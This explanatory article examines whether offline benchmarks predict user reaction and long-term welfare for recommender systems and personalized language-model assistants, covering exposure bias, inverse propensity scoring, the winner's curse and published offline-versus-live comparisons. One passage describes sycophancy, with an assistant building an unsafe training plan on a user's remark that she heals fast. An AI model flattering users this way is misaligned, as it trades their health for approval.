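# How well offline benchmarks predict whether personalized AI serves its users

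## What is being predicted, and from what

Personalized software adapts its output to each user, based on what that user has said or done before. The most familiar kind is the recommender system, which picks the products, songs or videos each visitor to a site sees. *Recommender Systems* (Castells and Jannach, 2023) dates its foundations to the 1990s. Assistants built on large language models became personalized much later. ChatGPT first gained a memory in April 2024, according to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's account of how that memory works.

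Developers of both kinds of system need to know whether a new version serves people better than the old one. Following users for months would give the best answer, but it is slow and expensive, so most developers first score the new version on stored or generated data, before any user has seen it. How useful that score is depends on what it predicts.

Suppose a nurse has used an assistant for a year. In other conversations, she has mentioned that she works nights every second week, that a knee injury ended her last attempt at running, that she owns a pair of dumbbells, and that she would like to run ten kilometres with her sister in the autumn. Now she asks for a training plan.

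### How the two kinds of system personalize

A fitness app with a recommender would handle the nurse's request by choosing from a library of, say, 500 recorded workouts. The app sometimes stores users' star ratings, but more often it stores traces of what they did, such as which videos they played. These records form a mostly empty table with a row for every user and a column for every workout. The algorithm estimates how useful each untried workout would be to the nurse, sorts the estimates and shows her the top ten. It may base the estimates on users with similar records (collaborative filtering) or on the features of workouts she has already liked (content-based filtering). Many working systems do both.

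A language-model assistant writes a plan instead of choosing one from a library. It starts from a user profile, which is the stored facts, preferences and past messages that personalization draws on. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources. Most of this has nothing to do with exercise, so the software selects the facts that bear on the request, presumably the nurse's knee and night shifts but not her tax return. The model then receives those facts along with her request and writes the plan. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes systems that put user information straight into the prompt, systems that search an external memory, and systems that fine-tune the model, or train it further, on data about the user.

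Each step can fail separately. The software may retrieve the knee injury, but the model may still write a poor plan around it. Stored facts also go stale, so a knee that was sore in March should not dictate a plan in September. OpenAI describes a background process that revises stored facts as time passes, for example by changing a planned trip to a past one.

### Three things to measure, and two links between them

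The developer of the nurse's assistant could measure the quality of its plan with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. OpenAI describes one such test of memory, in which the model gets a prompt that requires a fact about the user and is rewarded for using that fact correctly. In the nurse's case, the test would include a stored chat history that mentions the knee injury, and a plan would score a point if it limited strain on the knee.

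The developer could instead look at her immediate reaction, which here means anything from a few seconds to a few weeks later. She might choose this plan over another, give it a thumbs-up, or come back the next day with a question. Return visits are one measure of what companies call engagement, or how much people use a system. Other measures are clicks, time and messages.

The developer could also wait until the following spring and find out how the nurse is doing. That would measure user welfare, which is how well the user fares over time, by her own considered judgment or by an outcome such as learning, health or relationships. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) use "well-being" in much this sense in *Position*. They would count outcomes such as reduced regret and sustained progress toward goals, which may appear only days or weeks after a conversation ends. They also point out that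 pleasure and welfare can diverge in either direction, as when an athlete is uncomfortable in the gym but proud of the result. The user's judgment can also differ from the outcome, since the nurse might miss the race and still be glad she took up swimming.

Whether benchmarks predict service to users therefore depends on two links, from benchmark score to immediate reaction and from immediate reaction to welfare. Either can fail alone. Suppose a plan earns full marks for taking account of the nurse's knee, shifts and dumbbells, but is nine pages long, and she gives up on page two. The benchmark failed to predict her reaction, though her reaction was a good guide to whether the plan would help her. Now suppose a plan praises her determination and promises ten kilometres in five weeks. A benchmark built from past users' choices correctly predicts that she will love it, but her reaction is a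 poor guide to her welfare, because her knee gives out in week four.

Both the score and the reaction are proxies, which people measure because the outcome that matters is slow to appear, expensive to measure or hidden. The second link, from reaction to benefit, is easier to overlook because asking people what they prefer feels like asking what is good for them. Denton, Davani and colleagues argue in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) that current methods of training assistants depend on this link, treating preference in the moment as "a reliable proxy for what will benefit" users and society over time.

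A benchmark can also predict users' welfare without predicting their reactions. If physiotherapists wrote the scoring rule, the scores might forecast the state of the nurse's knee quite well even if users found the highest-scoring plans dull. A weak link between scores and users' reactions is a problem for a company that wants to forecast usage, but it does not by itself show that a benchmark is useless as a guide to welfare.

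### Offline evaluation and the A/B test

Offline evaluation scores a system on stored or generated data, with no live user reacting to its output. Castells and Jannach distinguish it by timing, since the test data exist before the system makes its recommendations, which users never receive. The fitness app could hide the last month of every user's record, run its algorithm on the earlier months, and count how many of the hidden workouts appear in its top ten recommendations. An assistant's developer could do something similar with stored or invented conversations.

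In an A/B test, a company randomly gives users one of two versions of a system and compares the results. Half the assistant's users might keep the old memory while the other half, the nurse among them, get the new one. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be chance must come from the version. A company could in principle wait a year and then ask both halves about their knees, but Castells and Jannach give weeks as the typical duration, and the usual outcomes are clicks, sales and customer retention. An ordinary A/B test therefore measures immediate reaction, which makes it the natural check on the first link but little help with the second.

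*Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) adds the user study, in which researchers observe participants in a controlled setting, and describes offline evaluation as the dominant approach in recommender research. Much of the reason is that few academics have a live platform to experiment on. Companies do, but they can run only a limited number of tests. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes a program at Meta in which each live measurement of engagement takes seven days. Teams there have many more candidate versions than they can test, so they use offline scores to choose which ones to test live.

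### Reading the scores

Three metrics recur in offline work. Recall at k is the share of all relevant items that a system places among its first k. If five stored facts bear on the nurse's plan and the software retrieves four of them in its first ten results, recall at 10 is 0.8. Root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings, so large errors count disproportionately. Discounted cumulative gain divides each item's relevance by a number that grows with its position in the list, usually log2(position + 1), and adds up the results. With that divisor, a good workout counts in full in first place and half as much in third.

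Researchers often divide that last sum by the best score any ordering could reach, which gives a normalized value (nDCG) between 0 and 1. Root-mean-square error was standard for almost two decades, until the field turned from predicting ratings to ordering lists. More recently, *Evoking User Memory* (2026) applies recall to the step in which an assistant retrieves facts about the user.

All of these score one system against stored records. To learn whether the scores forecast anything, a researcher needs several systems and a second ordering of them, taken from real use. Suppose a company builds four versions of the assistant and, at great expense, ranks them in all three ways (the figures are invented):

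| Version | Rank on the benchmark | Rank by users' reaction in an A/B test | Rank by users' welfare a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Rank correlation measures how similarly two such columns order the same items, from -1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). Kendall's tau is the number of pairs the columns order the same way minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. Four versions make six pairs. The benchmark and the A/B test agree on four and disagree on two (A against B, C against D), so tau is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. Spearman's rho is 1 − 6S/(n(n² − 1)), where S is the sum of the squared differences between each system's two ranks and n is the number of systems. For the same two columns, S is 4 and rho is 0.6. The second link, between the A/B test and the welfare ranking, looks stronger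 because they disagree on only one pair, which gives a tau of 0.67 and a rho of 0.8.

The benchmark and welfare agree on three pairs and disagree on three, and both coefficients are exactly 0, even though each of the two links connecting them is fairly strong.

Even in a large dataset, a benchmark can correlate with users' reactions, and those reactions with users' welfare, without the benchmark correlating with welfare. If the first two correlations are a and b, the correlation between the benchmark and welfare can be as low as ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)), which is 0 for correlations of 0.6 and 0.8. If the benchmark were related to welfare only through users' reactions, we would expect a correlation near the product, 0.48. We can't tell which case applies without measuring welfare.

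When a comparison covers only a few systems, a benchmark can match the live ranking by luck. Four systems can be ordered in 24 ways, so a benchmark that ranks them at random has a 1 in 24 chance of matching the live ranking exactly. Rank correlation also ignores the size of the gaps between systems, so it treats a near-tie the same as a large difference.

### Two kinds of validity

Psychologists faced these problems long before computer scientists, because nobody can observe intelligence or personality directly either. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) set out several ways to validate a test, two of which matter here.

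Predictive validity is how well differences in test scores predict differences in the later outcome that matters. To measure it, a researcher gives the test, later measures the outcome independently for the same subjects, and correlates the two. With AI benchmarks, the subjects are AI systems. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) compares models to test takers and the data to test items. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) defines a leaderboard's predictive validity as the correlation between a ranking from inside the test and one from outside it. The table above makes the same comparison for versions A to D. The benchmark there has some predictive validity for users' reactions but none for their welfare, so a claim of predictive validity has to specify the outcome.

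A test has construct validity if it measures what it is named after. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In the GSM8K benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. For the nurse, the phenomenon might be "personalization", the task a request for a plan given her history, and the metric whether the plan mentions her knee. But a plan can mention her knee and then prescribe box jumps, so this benchmark would measure whether plans mention her knee rather than whether they are personalized.

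A test can have one kind of validity without the other. A recall benchmark may measure recall perfectly but not predict which version users prefer, perhaps because every current version recalls the facts well enough and users choose on other grounds. A benchmark that doesn't measure what its name suggests may still predict user ratings by accident, for example because it favours long plans and users happen to like them. It will stop predicting ratings once developers notice and start padding their plans.

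Li and colleagues divide the first link into parts that a developer can check in order. Their offline evaluator uses a classifier trained on logged conversations to predict a user behaviour. That behaviour has to represent the outcome that the A/B test measures; otherwise the result is "a precise score for the wrong construct". The classifier also has to respond to real differences between candidate assistants, including behaviour unlike anything in the logs. Finally, the test conversations and the method of combining their scores have to preserve the differences that would appear among live users. For example, if nobody in the test conversations returns with an old injury, the test could not reveal an improvement in the assistant's memory. The order matters because later adjustments can't fix a poor choice of behaviour to predict.

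### Who can mark the nurse's plan

The recommender's developer can check a prediction against the log, which shows whether the nurse finished workout 212. This evidence is noisy, because people finish things they dislike, but it is her own behaviour and can be counted without interpretation. Her training plan is free text written only when she asked for it, so no log records her reaction to it. The developer would learn little from comparing the plan with a stored model answer, because two excellent plans might have hardly a sentence in common.

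Hiring experts only partly helps. A physiotherapist can say whether the plan is safe for a damaged knee, but not whether it suits this woman, with her shifts and her sister. Only she can judge that, and she takes no part in an offline test. Castells and Jannach make the same objection to using outside assessors for recommendations. Web search evaluation can reasonably assume that a page answers a query equally well for everyone who types it, but that simplification doesn't hold for recommendation. They conclude that offline evaluation needs data from the actual users.

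Developers use language models in her place. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score or compare outputs as a person would otherwise do. For example, it might be given the nurse's profile and two plans and asked to pick the one that suits her. A simulated user is a language model prompted to act as a person and converse with the system, rate it, or both. The usual baseline is the generic response, which is the answer the same model gives without any user profile. Comparing against it shows how much the profile changed the answer. ChatGPT users can get a generic response by opening a temporary chat and selecting "Unpersonalized".

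Another hazard is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user when it should not. Anderson and colleagues include responses that affirm the user's framing even when the evidence for it is weak. If the nurse once said that she heals fast, a sycophantic assistant may base the five-week plan on that remark. She would probably like the plan, and an LLM judge with the same remark in its prompt might well prefer it too.

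## Theory and simulation: why a score on stored data can mislead

A log records only how people reacted to what the old system showed them. If the fitness app never offered the nurse a swimming workout, her row in the table has a blank under swimming, and an offline test cannot show whether a new algorithm is right to recommend it. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) compares this to medicine, where a doctor sees how a patient fared on one drug but not how she would have fared on the other. Statisticians call the unseen outcome a counterfactual. Exposure bias is the distortion that arises because the old system chose what people could react to.

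Most offline tests assume that an item without recorded feedback is irrelevant, a practice described in *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (Otero and Parapar, 2026). An algorithm therefore gets no credit for recommending a workout that the user would have liked but never saw. Algorithms that recommend popular or heavily displayed items score higher because users had more chances to click those items.

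### Two items and a thousand users

Suppose the app has 1,000 users and only two items, A and B. The old system shows each user one item at random, with a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of B. It shows A to 900 users, of whom 90 click, and B to 100 users, of whom 20 click.

A developer compares two replacements, one that always shows A and one that always shows B. She hides the 110 clicks and counts how many each replacement would have matched. "Always A" matches 90, or 82%, and "always B" matches 20, or 18%. But people who saw B clicked it 20% of the time, while people who saw A clicked it 10% of the time. Showing B to everyone should therefore get about 200 clicks, compared with 100 for A. The test mostly measured how often the old system had shown each item. More data would not help, because a million users in the same proportions would give the same 82%.

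The error can also grow if the developer trusts the test. Her next version might show A to 990 people and B to 10. She can expect about 99 clicks on A and 2 on B, so "always A" would match about 98% of clicks in the new log. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) describes the general form of this loop, in which only recommended items receive feedback, and adding that feedback to the test set reinforces the evaluation's bias.

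Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, point out that a test on stored data favours algorithms similar to the one that collected the data. They simulated communities of 100 users and, in one set of runs, retrained the recommenders at every step on behaviour that earlier recommendations had shaped. The users' choices became more alike, without a matching gain in how much they benefited from the items. The users who did relatively badly were those whose behaviour had converged the most, so an average over all users would partly hide the harm.

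### Inverse propensity scoring

The standard correction is inverse propensity scoring, which divides each logged success by its propensity, the probability that the old system would show that item to that user.

Take "always B", and a user who would click B if she saw it. The old system showed her B with probability p. If it did, she adds 1/p to the total, and if it didn't, she adds nothing. On average she adds p × 1/p = 1, which is what she would have added if everyone had seen B. A user who would not click B adds 0 either way. Dividing the total by the number of users therefore gives, on average, the click rate that B would get if everyone saw it. For the log above:

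- Always A: (90 / 0.9) / 1,000 = 100 / 1,000 = 0.10
- Always B: (20 / 0.1) / 1,000 = 200 / 1,000 = 0.20

If the replacement chooses at random, the developer also multiplies each success by the probability that the replacement would show that item. A replacement that shows A or B with equal probability scores 0.15.

In this example she could have skipped the weights and divided each item's clicks by the number of people who saw it, because every user had the same chance of seeing B. The weights matter when that chance varies from user to user. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) illustrates this with a medical study of two treatments for kidney stones. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and a less invasive procedure in 83%. But doctors had mostly used surgery for large stones, which are harder to treat. Surgery did better on both small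 stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). If we divide each success by the share of patients with that stone size who got that treatment, surgery comes out at 83% and the other procedure at 78%, the reverse of the raw figures. This correction works only if stone size is the only reason the two groups differed.

Schnabel and colleagues tested the correction on film ratings whose true values they knew, because they had filled in the whole table with a model. They revealed about 5% of the ratings, with high ratings more likely to appear, as in real data. One of their deliberately flawed predictors mistook some one-star films for five-star films, and another mistook the same number of four-star films for five-star films. Their true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026 stars, respectively. On the visible ratings alone, the errors were 0.011 and 0.173, so the worse predictor looked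 far better, because few of the one-star ratings it got wrong were visible. The weighted estimates matched the true values to three decimals.

### What the correction assumes

The developer has to know the probabilities. If she wrongly believed that the old system showed B to 20% of users, her estimate for B would be (20 / 0.2) / 1,000 = 0.10, and B's advantage would disappear. Rough estimates can still be useful. In the experiments of Schnabel and colleagues, weighting with estimated probabilities never did worse than not weighting. Setting the probabilities deliberately is safer than estimating them. Netflix serves a small share of its traffic at random and logs the exact probability of each choice (Kong, Abbasi and colleagues, 2026, *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix*).

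The old system must also have shown every option some of the time. If it always gave the nurse strength workouts, no weighting of the data can reveal her opinion of swimming. Many working systems are deterministic, meaning they always show whatever they rank highest. Jeunen (2019) concludes in *Revisiting Offline Evaluation for Implicit-Feedback Recommender Systems* that weighting techniques "lose all practical value" for such systems.

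Finally, users must not change their behavior in response to the new system. Bottou and colleagues, who worked on advertising in the Bing search engine, say their method estimates how the system would have performed with a different model "without incurring user or advertiser reactions". People may click B 20% of the time because it is a novelty, shown to only one user in ten. If everyone saw it daily, they might tire of it, and the log would contain no sign of this.

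### Small probabilities, large errors

Even when all the assumptions hold, the estimate is right only on average. If an item's true click rate is r and the old system showed it with probability p, the variance of one user's contribution is r/p − r², which grows without limit as p approaches zero. With 1,000 users, the standard error is about 1 percentage point for A and 4.4 points for B.

If the old system had instead shown B with probability 0.001, about one user in the log would have seen it. In 82% of such logs, nobody clicks B and the estimate is 0. A single click makes the estimate (1 / 0.001) / 1,000, or 100%. The estimates average to the correct 20% across many logs, but no single log gives an estimate close to that.

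Real catalogues are far larger than two items. *Offline Evaluation of Reward-Optimizing Recommender Systems* (Aouali, Benhalloum and colleagues, 2021), a position paper mostly from the advertising company Criteo, describes a system that shows its top-ranked item 99% of the time and spreads the remaining 1% over a million others. In a million recommendations to one type of user, the system shows these other items only 10,000 times in total, so most appear once or never. About 100 of those 10,000 recommendations lead to a click, and the method estimates a click rate of 10,000% for each clicked item, although the true rate for a poor item in the example is 1%.

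Developers limit such numbers by capping the weights or discarding the most extreme ones. Bottou and colleagues got consistent results by ignoring records whose weights exceeded the fifth largest. But this brings back some bias. Aouali and colleagues also object that the choice of cap then determines whether an item shown once and clicked once appears to beat the existing system.

### Why the correction hardly carries over to free text

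With a language-model assistant, the "item" is an entire answer. The old assistant wrote the nurse one training plan, and the new assistant will almost certainly never write the same plan word for word. The weight for a logged plan is the probability that the new model would write it, divided by the probability that the old one would. Each of these is a product over all the plan's tokens (words or parts of words), so small differences compound. For a 200-token plan, the weight is about 190 million if the new model assigns each token a 10% higher probability than the old one did, and below one billionth if it assigns each a 10% lower probability. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) adds that developers who use a closed model through its public interface often can't see these probabilities.

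Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested this reweighting method on 4,961 real prompts and five versions of an assistant, one of them deliberately unhelpful. It ranked pairs of versions correctly 38% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adjusting the weights so that a few records no longer dominated raised accuracy only to 47%. The old assistant had rarely written the kind of answer the new ones typically gave, and no weighting can make up for answers missing from the log. Accuracy reached 94% when the versions generated new answers and an LLM judge, calibrated on a small set of trusted ratings, scored them. But those trusted ratings came from GPT-5, a stronger model, so the experiment doesn't show how well any of these methods predicts users' ratings.

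Reweighting is still feasible when the system chooses among only a few options. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) reduces each turn of a coaching chatbot to the tool and style it used, and weights the logs by those two choices. The nurse's developer could do the same to compare asking about injuries first with writing the plan immediately, but not to compare the wording of two plans.

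Text has an advantage over recommendations because a new answer is very easy to produce, and only the person's reaction is missing. Language-model researchers increasingly generate that reaction too, with LLM judges and simulated users. Xiang and colleagues correct the LLM judge's scores using human ratings of an older model's answers, giving more weight to answers closest in meaning to the new model's. For assistants that act in several steps, *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) replaces reweighting with a learned simulation of what would happen next. Otero and Parapar apply the idea to recommenders, using a language model to fill in the missing ratings. All of these methods fill gaps in the log with predictions, so their scores are only as accurate as those predictions.

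### Choosing the winner of a noisy test

Suppose a developer has removed every bias, so that each version's score equals its true value plus a random error. The scores will still mislead her if she uses them to pick the best version, because the version with the highest score probably ranks first partly by luck.

A simple case shows the size of the effect. Let the score be S = V + E, where the true value V and the error E are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and equal variance. V and E are then statistically interchangeable, so each accounts for half of a given score on average. A version that scores 4 points above average is probably about 2 points better than average. When the variances differ, the true value's expected share of the score is Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E)). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives this formula for models trained to imitate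 human ratings.

If V and E each have a standard deviation of one point and the developer tests 100 versions, the top score will be about 3.5 points above average, but that version's true advantage will be only about 1.8 points. She still gains by choosing it. If an A/B test then finds half the improvement the benchmark showed, that isn't evidence that the benchmark is biased, because an unbiased benchmark with this much noise would show the same gap.

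Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that the option with the highest estimated value is, on average, worth less than its estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased. In their example (reproduced in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse*), three options are each worth zero and each estimate has a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85.

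Normal errors are a fairly mild case, because a higher score still implies a higher expected value. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that this can fail when extreme errors are more common. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the true values, a higher score among the top scorers goes with a lower true value. A benchmark might behave this way if a few versions exploited a flaw in its scoring rule, for example by repeating every stored fact about the nurse in every answer.

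Filling gaps in the log with a model's predictions makes selection riskier, because the developer can end up choosing the option whose results the model overestimates most. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, found 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven decisions, and all but two had evaluated them with a model's predictions. They then simulated the assignment of refugees to cities in a world where no method could beat random assignment. The usual model-based evaluation still showed employment gains of around 60%. Choosing the assignments with one half of the data and evaluating them with the other half doesn't reliably fix the problem, because two models can share the same systematic errors. The simulation shows that a large, stable gain in predicted outcomes can appear when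 there is no real gain, but it doesn't prove that real refugee matching fails. One of the original studies has since been followed by estimates from the same researchers that don't rely on such predictions.

### Offline scores in simulated worlds

These arguments establish that offline scores can mislead, but not how often they do. Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020) approached that question by simulation in *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* They ran eleven recommenders in six artificial environments, most with 1,000 users and 1,700 items. The recommenders included one that chose at random, one that showed everybody the most popular items, several neural networks, and an "oracle" with access to the true ratings. The users were simple formulas rather than language models. In one environment, for example, each user had a taste for certain topics, grew fonder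 of a topic after seeing it, and got bored if it came up too often.

In the larger environments, Krauth and colleagues started each recommender with 100,000 ratings, which they used to tune it and compute its offline scores (nDCG and root-mean-square error). The recommender then repeatedly made recommendations, observed the ratings and retrained until it had 200,000 ratings. Its "online performance" was the average rating of everything it had recommended.

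Better offline scores went with better online performance in all six environments, but beyond a certain point, further gains in nDCG improved users' ratings very little. Krauth and colleagues therefore question the value of pursuing small offline improvements. Competition on a mature benchmark is usually over improvements of this size.

One exception was the popularity recommender in the environment with changing tastes, which scored about as badly offline as the random one but did much better online. It had pushed users towards a few topics until they came to like them. When Krauth and colleagues switched off the changes in taste and kept everything else the same, its advantage disappeared. No test on stored ratings could have predicted that advantage, and the higher ratings don't show whether such users are better off.

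Rankings also depended on the amount of starting data. The LLORMA method had a fairly low nDCG offline, where the test trained it on 80,000 ratings at a time, but its score rose to 0.948 with the full 100,000. The Bayesian version of matrix factorization, a standard technique that summarizes users and items as short lists of numbers, did better than another version in the full-size environments but worse when both started with only 1,000 ratings, about one per user. The 1,000-rating result is weaker evidence than the main results because it comes from a single run, while they average ten.

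The positive result comes from favourable conditions. Krauth and colleagues drew the starting ratings uniformly at random, which removes exposure bias by design. In the two-item example, this would mean showing A and B to 500 people each. The log would then hold about 50 clicks on A and 100 on B, and the naive test would correctly rank B higher. A high correlation is also easier to get when the recommenders being compared include a random one than when they are nearly equal, as a company's candidates usually are.

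A simulation can show that a mechanism is enough to produce an effect, as with the popularity recommender, and it lets researchers change one thing at a time, which no live platform allows. It can't show how common or how large the effect is among real people, because the researchers wrote the simulated users' behaviour. Krauth and colleagues say that success in simulation doesn't guarantee success in the real world, but they treat failure as strong evidence against a general-purpose recommender. That seems fair for an algorithm that can't learn even simple tastes, but less fair for one designed to exploit habits that the simulated users lack.

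Aouali and colleagues would go further and replace the usual offline metrics with simulations, since a simulation at least measures the reward that the system is supposed to produce. They acknowledge that the main difficulty is that a good simulator needs a model of users as complex as the recommender's own. They suggest that any move to simulation should probably wait for studies that compare both approaches, using A/B tests to decide between them.

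## Recommenders tested both offline and on live users

Few companies have published results for the same systems on both stored data and live users. At one extreme, the system that scored best offline did worst with live readers. At the other, a set of offline scores correctly predicted the live winner 97% of the time.

### Netflix after the star ratings

The best-known offline contest in the field was the Netflix Prize, which ended in 2009. Netflix offered a million dollars to anyone who could predict members' star ratings with a root-mean-square error 10% lower than its own system's. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015) write in *The Netflix Recommender System* that the company still used algorithms from the contest to predict ratings six years later, but the predicted rating was by then just one of the facts that members saw beside a title. Ratings had mattered more when Netflix mailed DVDs, because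 a rating was the main sign that a member had watched the film. Streaming recorded what people played and how they watched it. The contest had improved the prediction of ratings, but ratings were an incomplete guide to viewing, and Netflix found much better ways to help members choose than listing the titles with the highest predicted ratings.

Netflix's later offline tests use viewing data instead. A team might train 100 variants of a ranking algorithm on data up to two days ago, then check how high each one ranks the videos that members have played since. Promising variants go into an A/B test lasting two to six months, which compares hours of viewing and cancellations. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt do not find the offline tests "as highly predictive of A/B test outcomes as we would like". They give no correlation figure, but they attribute the problem to stored data, which favours algorithms that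 resemble the current one.

Intuition was no better at predicting A/B test results. When people compared two lists of titles similar to *House of Cards*, they tended to prefer the one that included the original version of the series. The other list, which was weighted more towards popular titles, did better in the A/B test.

### Offline winners that lost

In *Offline and online evaluation of news recommender systems at swissinfo.ch*, Garcin, Faltings and colleagues (2014) found that recommending the most popular stories was the best strategy on stored data and the worst with live readers. Recommenders that profiled each reader in real time raised the live click rate by up to 35%. A likely reason for the reversal is that the stored data recorded what people had read, and many had read the popular stories anyway. A reader who has just seen the top story on the front page has little use for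 a link to it, but an offline test counts that link as a success.

At Booking.com, better offline performance was close to useless as a guide to business results. The travel site had about 150 machine-learning models in use when Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez (2019), in *150 Successful Machine Learning Models*, compared improvements in the models with improvements in business metrics from randomized trials. The trade site Data Science Central reports the correlation between the two as −0.1. Bernardi and colleagues offer four explanations:

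- The earlier model may already have captured all the business there was to gain.
- The old and new models may agree about most users, so that few people see any difference.
- The new model may be better at predicting a proxy, such as clicks, that does not turn into bookings.
- Very accurate predictions may put people off, an effect they call the uncanny valley.

Only the proxy explanation implies that the developers chose the wrong offline target. In the first two cases, the new model may really be more accurate but have little or nothing left to improve. Bernardi and colleagues also found that slowing the site by about 30% reduced conversions by about 0.5%, so a more accurate model can do worse in a live test because it takes longer to compute, which ordinary accuracy scores don't measure.

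Selection may also have weakened the correlation, since companies mostly launch models that did well offline. In *Off-line vs. On-line Evaluation of Recommender Systems in Small E-commerce*, Peska and Vojtas (2020) avoided this problem by testing some of the worst offline performers along with the best on live users of a Czech travel agency. They scored 800 recommender variants on 18 offline metrics, then ran 12 of them for a month on 4,287 users.

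Ranking metrics such as nDCG correlated positively with clicks for visitors who had looked at only one or two tours. The correlation was weaker for visitors who had looked at more, and negative for those who had looked at 16 or more. Peska and Vojtas suggest that this last group had already seen the obvious choices.

The best and worst of the 12 live recommenders had almost the same offline scores, each with an nDCG of 0.21. Both matched tours by attributes such as destination and price. Visitors who had seen one to five tours clicked 1.12% of the best recommender's suggestions and 0.56% of the worst one's. Peska and Vojtas attribute this gap to a setting that kept the worst one from suggesting tours the visitor had already viewed. Smaller differences in this experiment are hard to trust because the 12 recommenders received only 928 clicks in total.

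Several offline metrics together might predict live results better than one. Maksai, Garcin and Faltings (2015), in *Predicting Online Performance of News Recommender Systems Through Richer Evaluation Metrics*, proposed combining accuracy with diversity, coverage of the catalogue and serendipity (how pleasantly surprising the suggestions are). Peska and Vojtas tried a similar approach, and their predicted click rates had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.39 with the actual rates. This was easier than predicting a new system's results, because they had data on 12 recommenders in three groups of users and held out one result at a time, so the model had already seen the same recommender's results in the other two groups. When they used the model to choose new recommenders for a second live test, the one chosen for clicks got a click rate of 0.69%, against 0.64% for the previous best, but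 the difference was not statistically significant.

### Closer agreement at Spotify and Amazon

Spotify's engineers could try about 200 ideas a week offline but only five in A/B tests. *Offline Evaluation to Make Decisions About Playlist Recommendation Algorithms* (Gruson, Chandar and colleagues, 2019) studied 12 recommenders that Spotify had tested live in summer 2018. Each chose from about 200 playlists, plus the user's recent listening. The live metric was the share of displayed playlists from which the user streamed a track for at least 30 seconds. The offline test estimated this share from other systems' logs, using inverse propensity scoring.

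The agreement depended heavily on the details of the correction. When Gruson and colleagues capped the weights at 100, tau was 0.33, meaning the estimates ordered 44 of the 66 pairs correctly. The recommender with the highest estimate had come fourth from the bottom in the live test. When they raised the cap to 100,000 and divided the total by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records, tau rose to 0.64, or 54 of 66 pairs. The two best recommenders in the live test now took the top two places, though in the wrong order. Dividing by the sum of the weights makes the estimate more stable because a few records with unusually large weights increase both the numerator and the denominator.

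The less accurate estimate also looked more certain, showing statistically significant differences between most pairs of recommenders. The more accurate estimate narrowed the candidates for first place to seven, including the five that were actually best. That helps a company choose which five ideas to test, but the estimate is less useful for forecasting the size of a gain. It put the best recommender at 2.6 times the baseline, while the live figure was 1.56 times.

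The tau of 0.64 is probably somewhat inflated, because Gruson and colleagues could compare several estimators with the live results and report which did best. A team without live results would not know which cap to use. Peska and Vojtas also note that the Spotify comparison left out the uncorrected log, so it cannot show how much the correction helped. Spotify had a log free of exposure bias, from sessions in which it shuffled the playlists at random, but that log contained only 6,285 sessions and its tau was 0.39.

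The closest agreement comes from product search, where shoppers type in what they want. *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) compared 114 pairs of ranking models at Amazon. The live test used interleaving, which merges two models' results into one list for the same shopper, and compared the models by the number of units people bought. The offline test used about two million logged searches and counted a product as relevant if the shopper had bought it.

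The nDCG of the first ten results predicted the live winner in 94% of all pairs, and in 97% of the 101 pairs with a statistically significant live difference. These figures imply that it was right in about 9 of the other 13 pairs, which is hardly better than guessing, but the live test could not reliably identify a winner in those pairs either.

The choice of label affected agreement with live results more than the choice of formula did. Wang and colleagues tried 36 metrics, and those that counted actual purchases all agreed with the live winner about 90% of the time or more. When they replaced purchases with each product's estimated probability of purchase, agreement fell to between 62% and 75%. Those estimates were corrected for the product's position on the page, so such a correction does not guarantee better prediction. The probability-based metrics also tended to show significant differences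 between slightly more pairs of models, so a statistically significant offline difference does not guarantee that the models are ranked correctly.

### How normalizing a score can reverse an order

Amazon's best metrics included normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), which divides each user's discounted cumulative gain by the best score possible for that user. *On (Normalised) Discounted Cumulative Gain as an Off-Policy Evaluation Metric* (Jeunen, Potapov and Ustimenko, 2023) shows that this division can reverse the ranking of two systems.

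Their example can be adapted to the fitness app. Suppose one version of the app shows every user only a strength workout and the other shows only yoga. The nurse would do one session a week if shown strength training and none if shown yoga. A colleague of hers would also do one session a week if shown strength training, but would average 2.5 a week if shown yoga.

| | Strength for everyone | Yoga for everyone |
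|---|---|---|
| Nurse's sessions | 1 | 0 |
| Colleague's sessions | 1 | 2.5 |
| **Average sessions (DCG)** | **1** | **1.25** |
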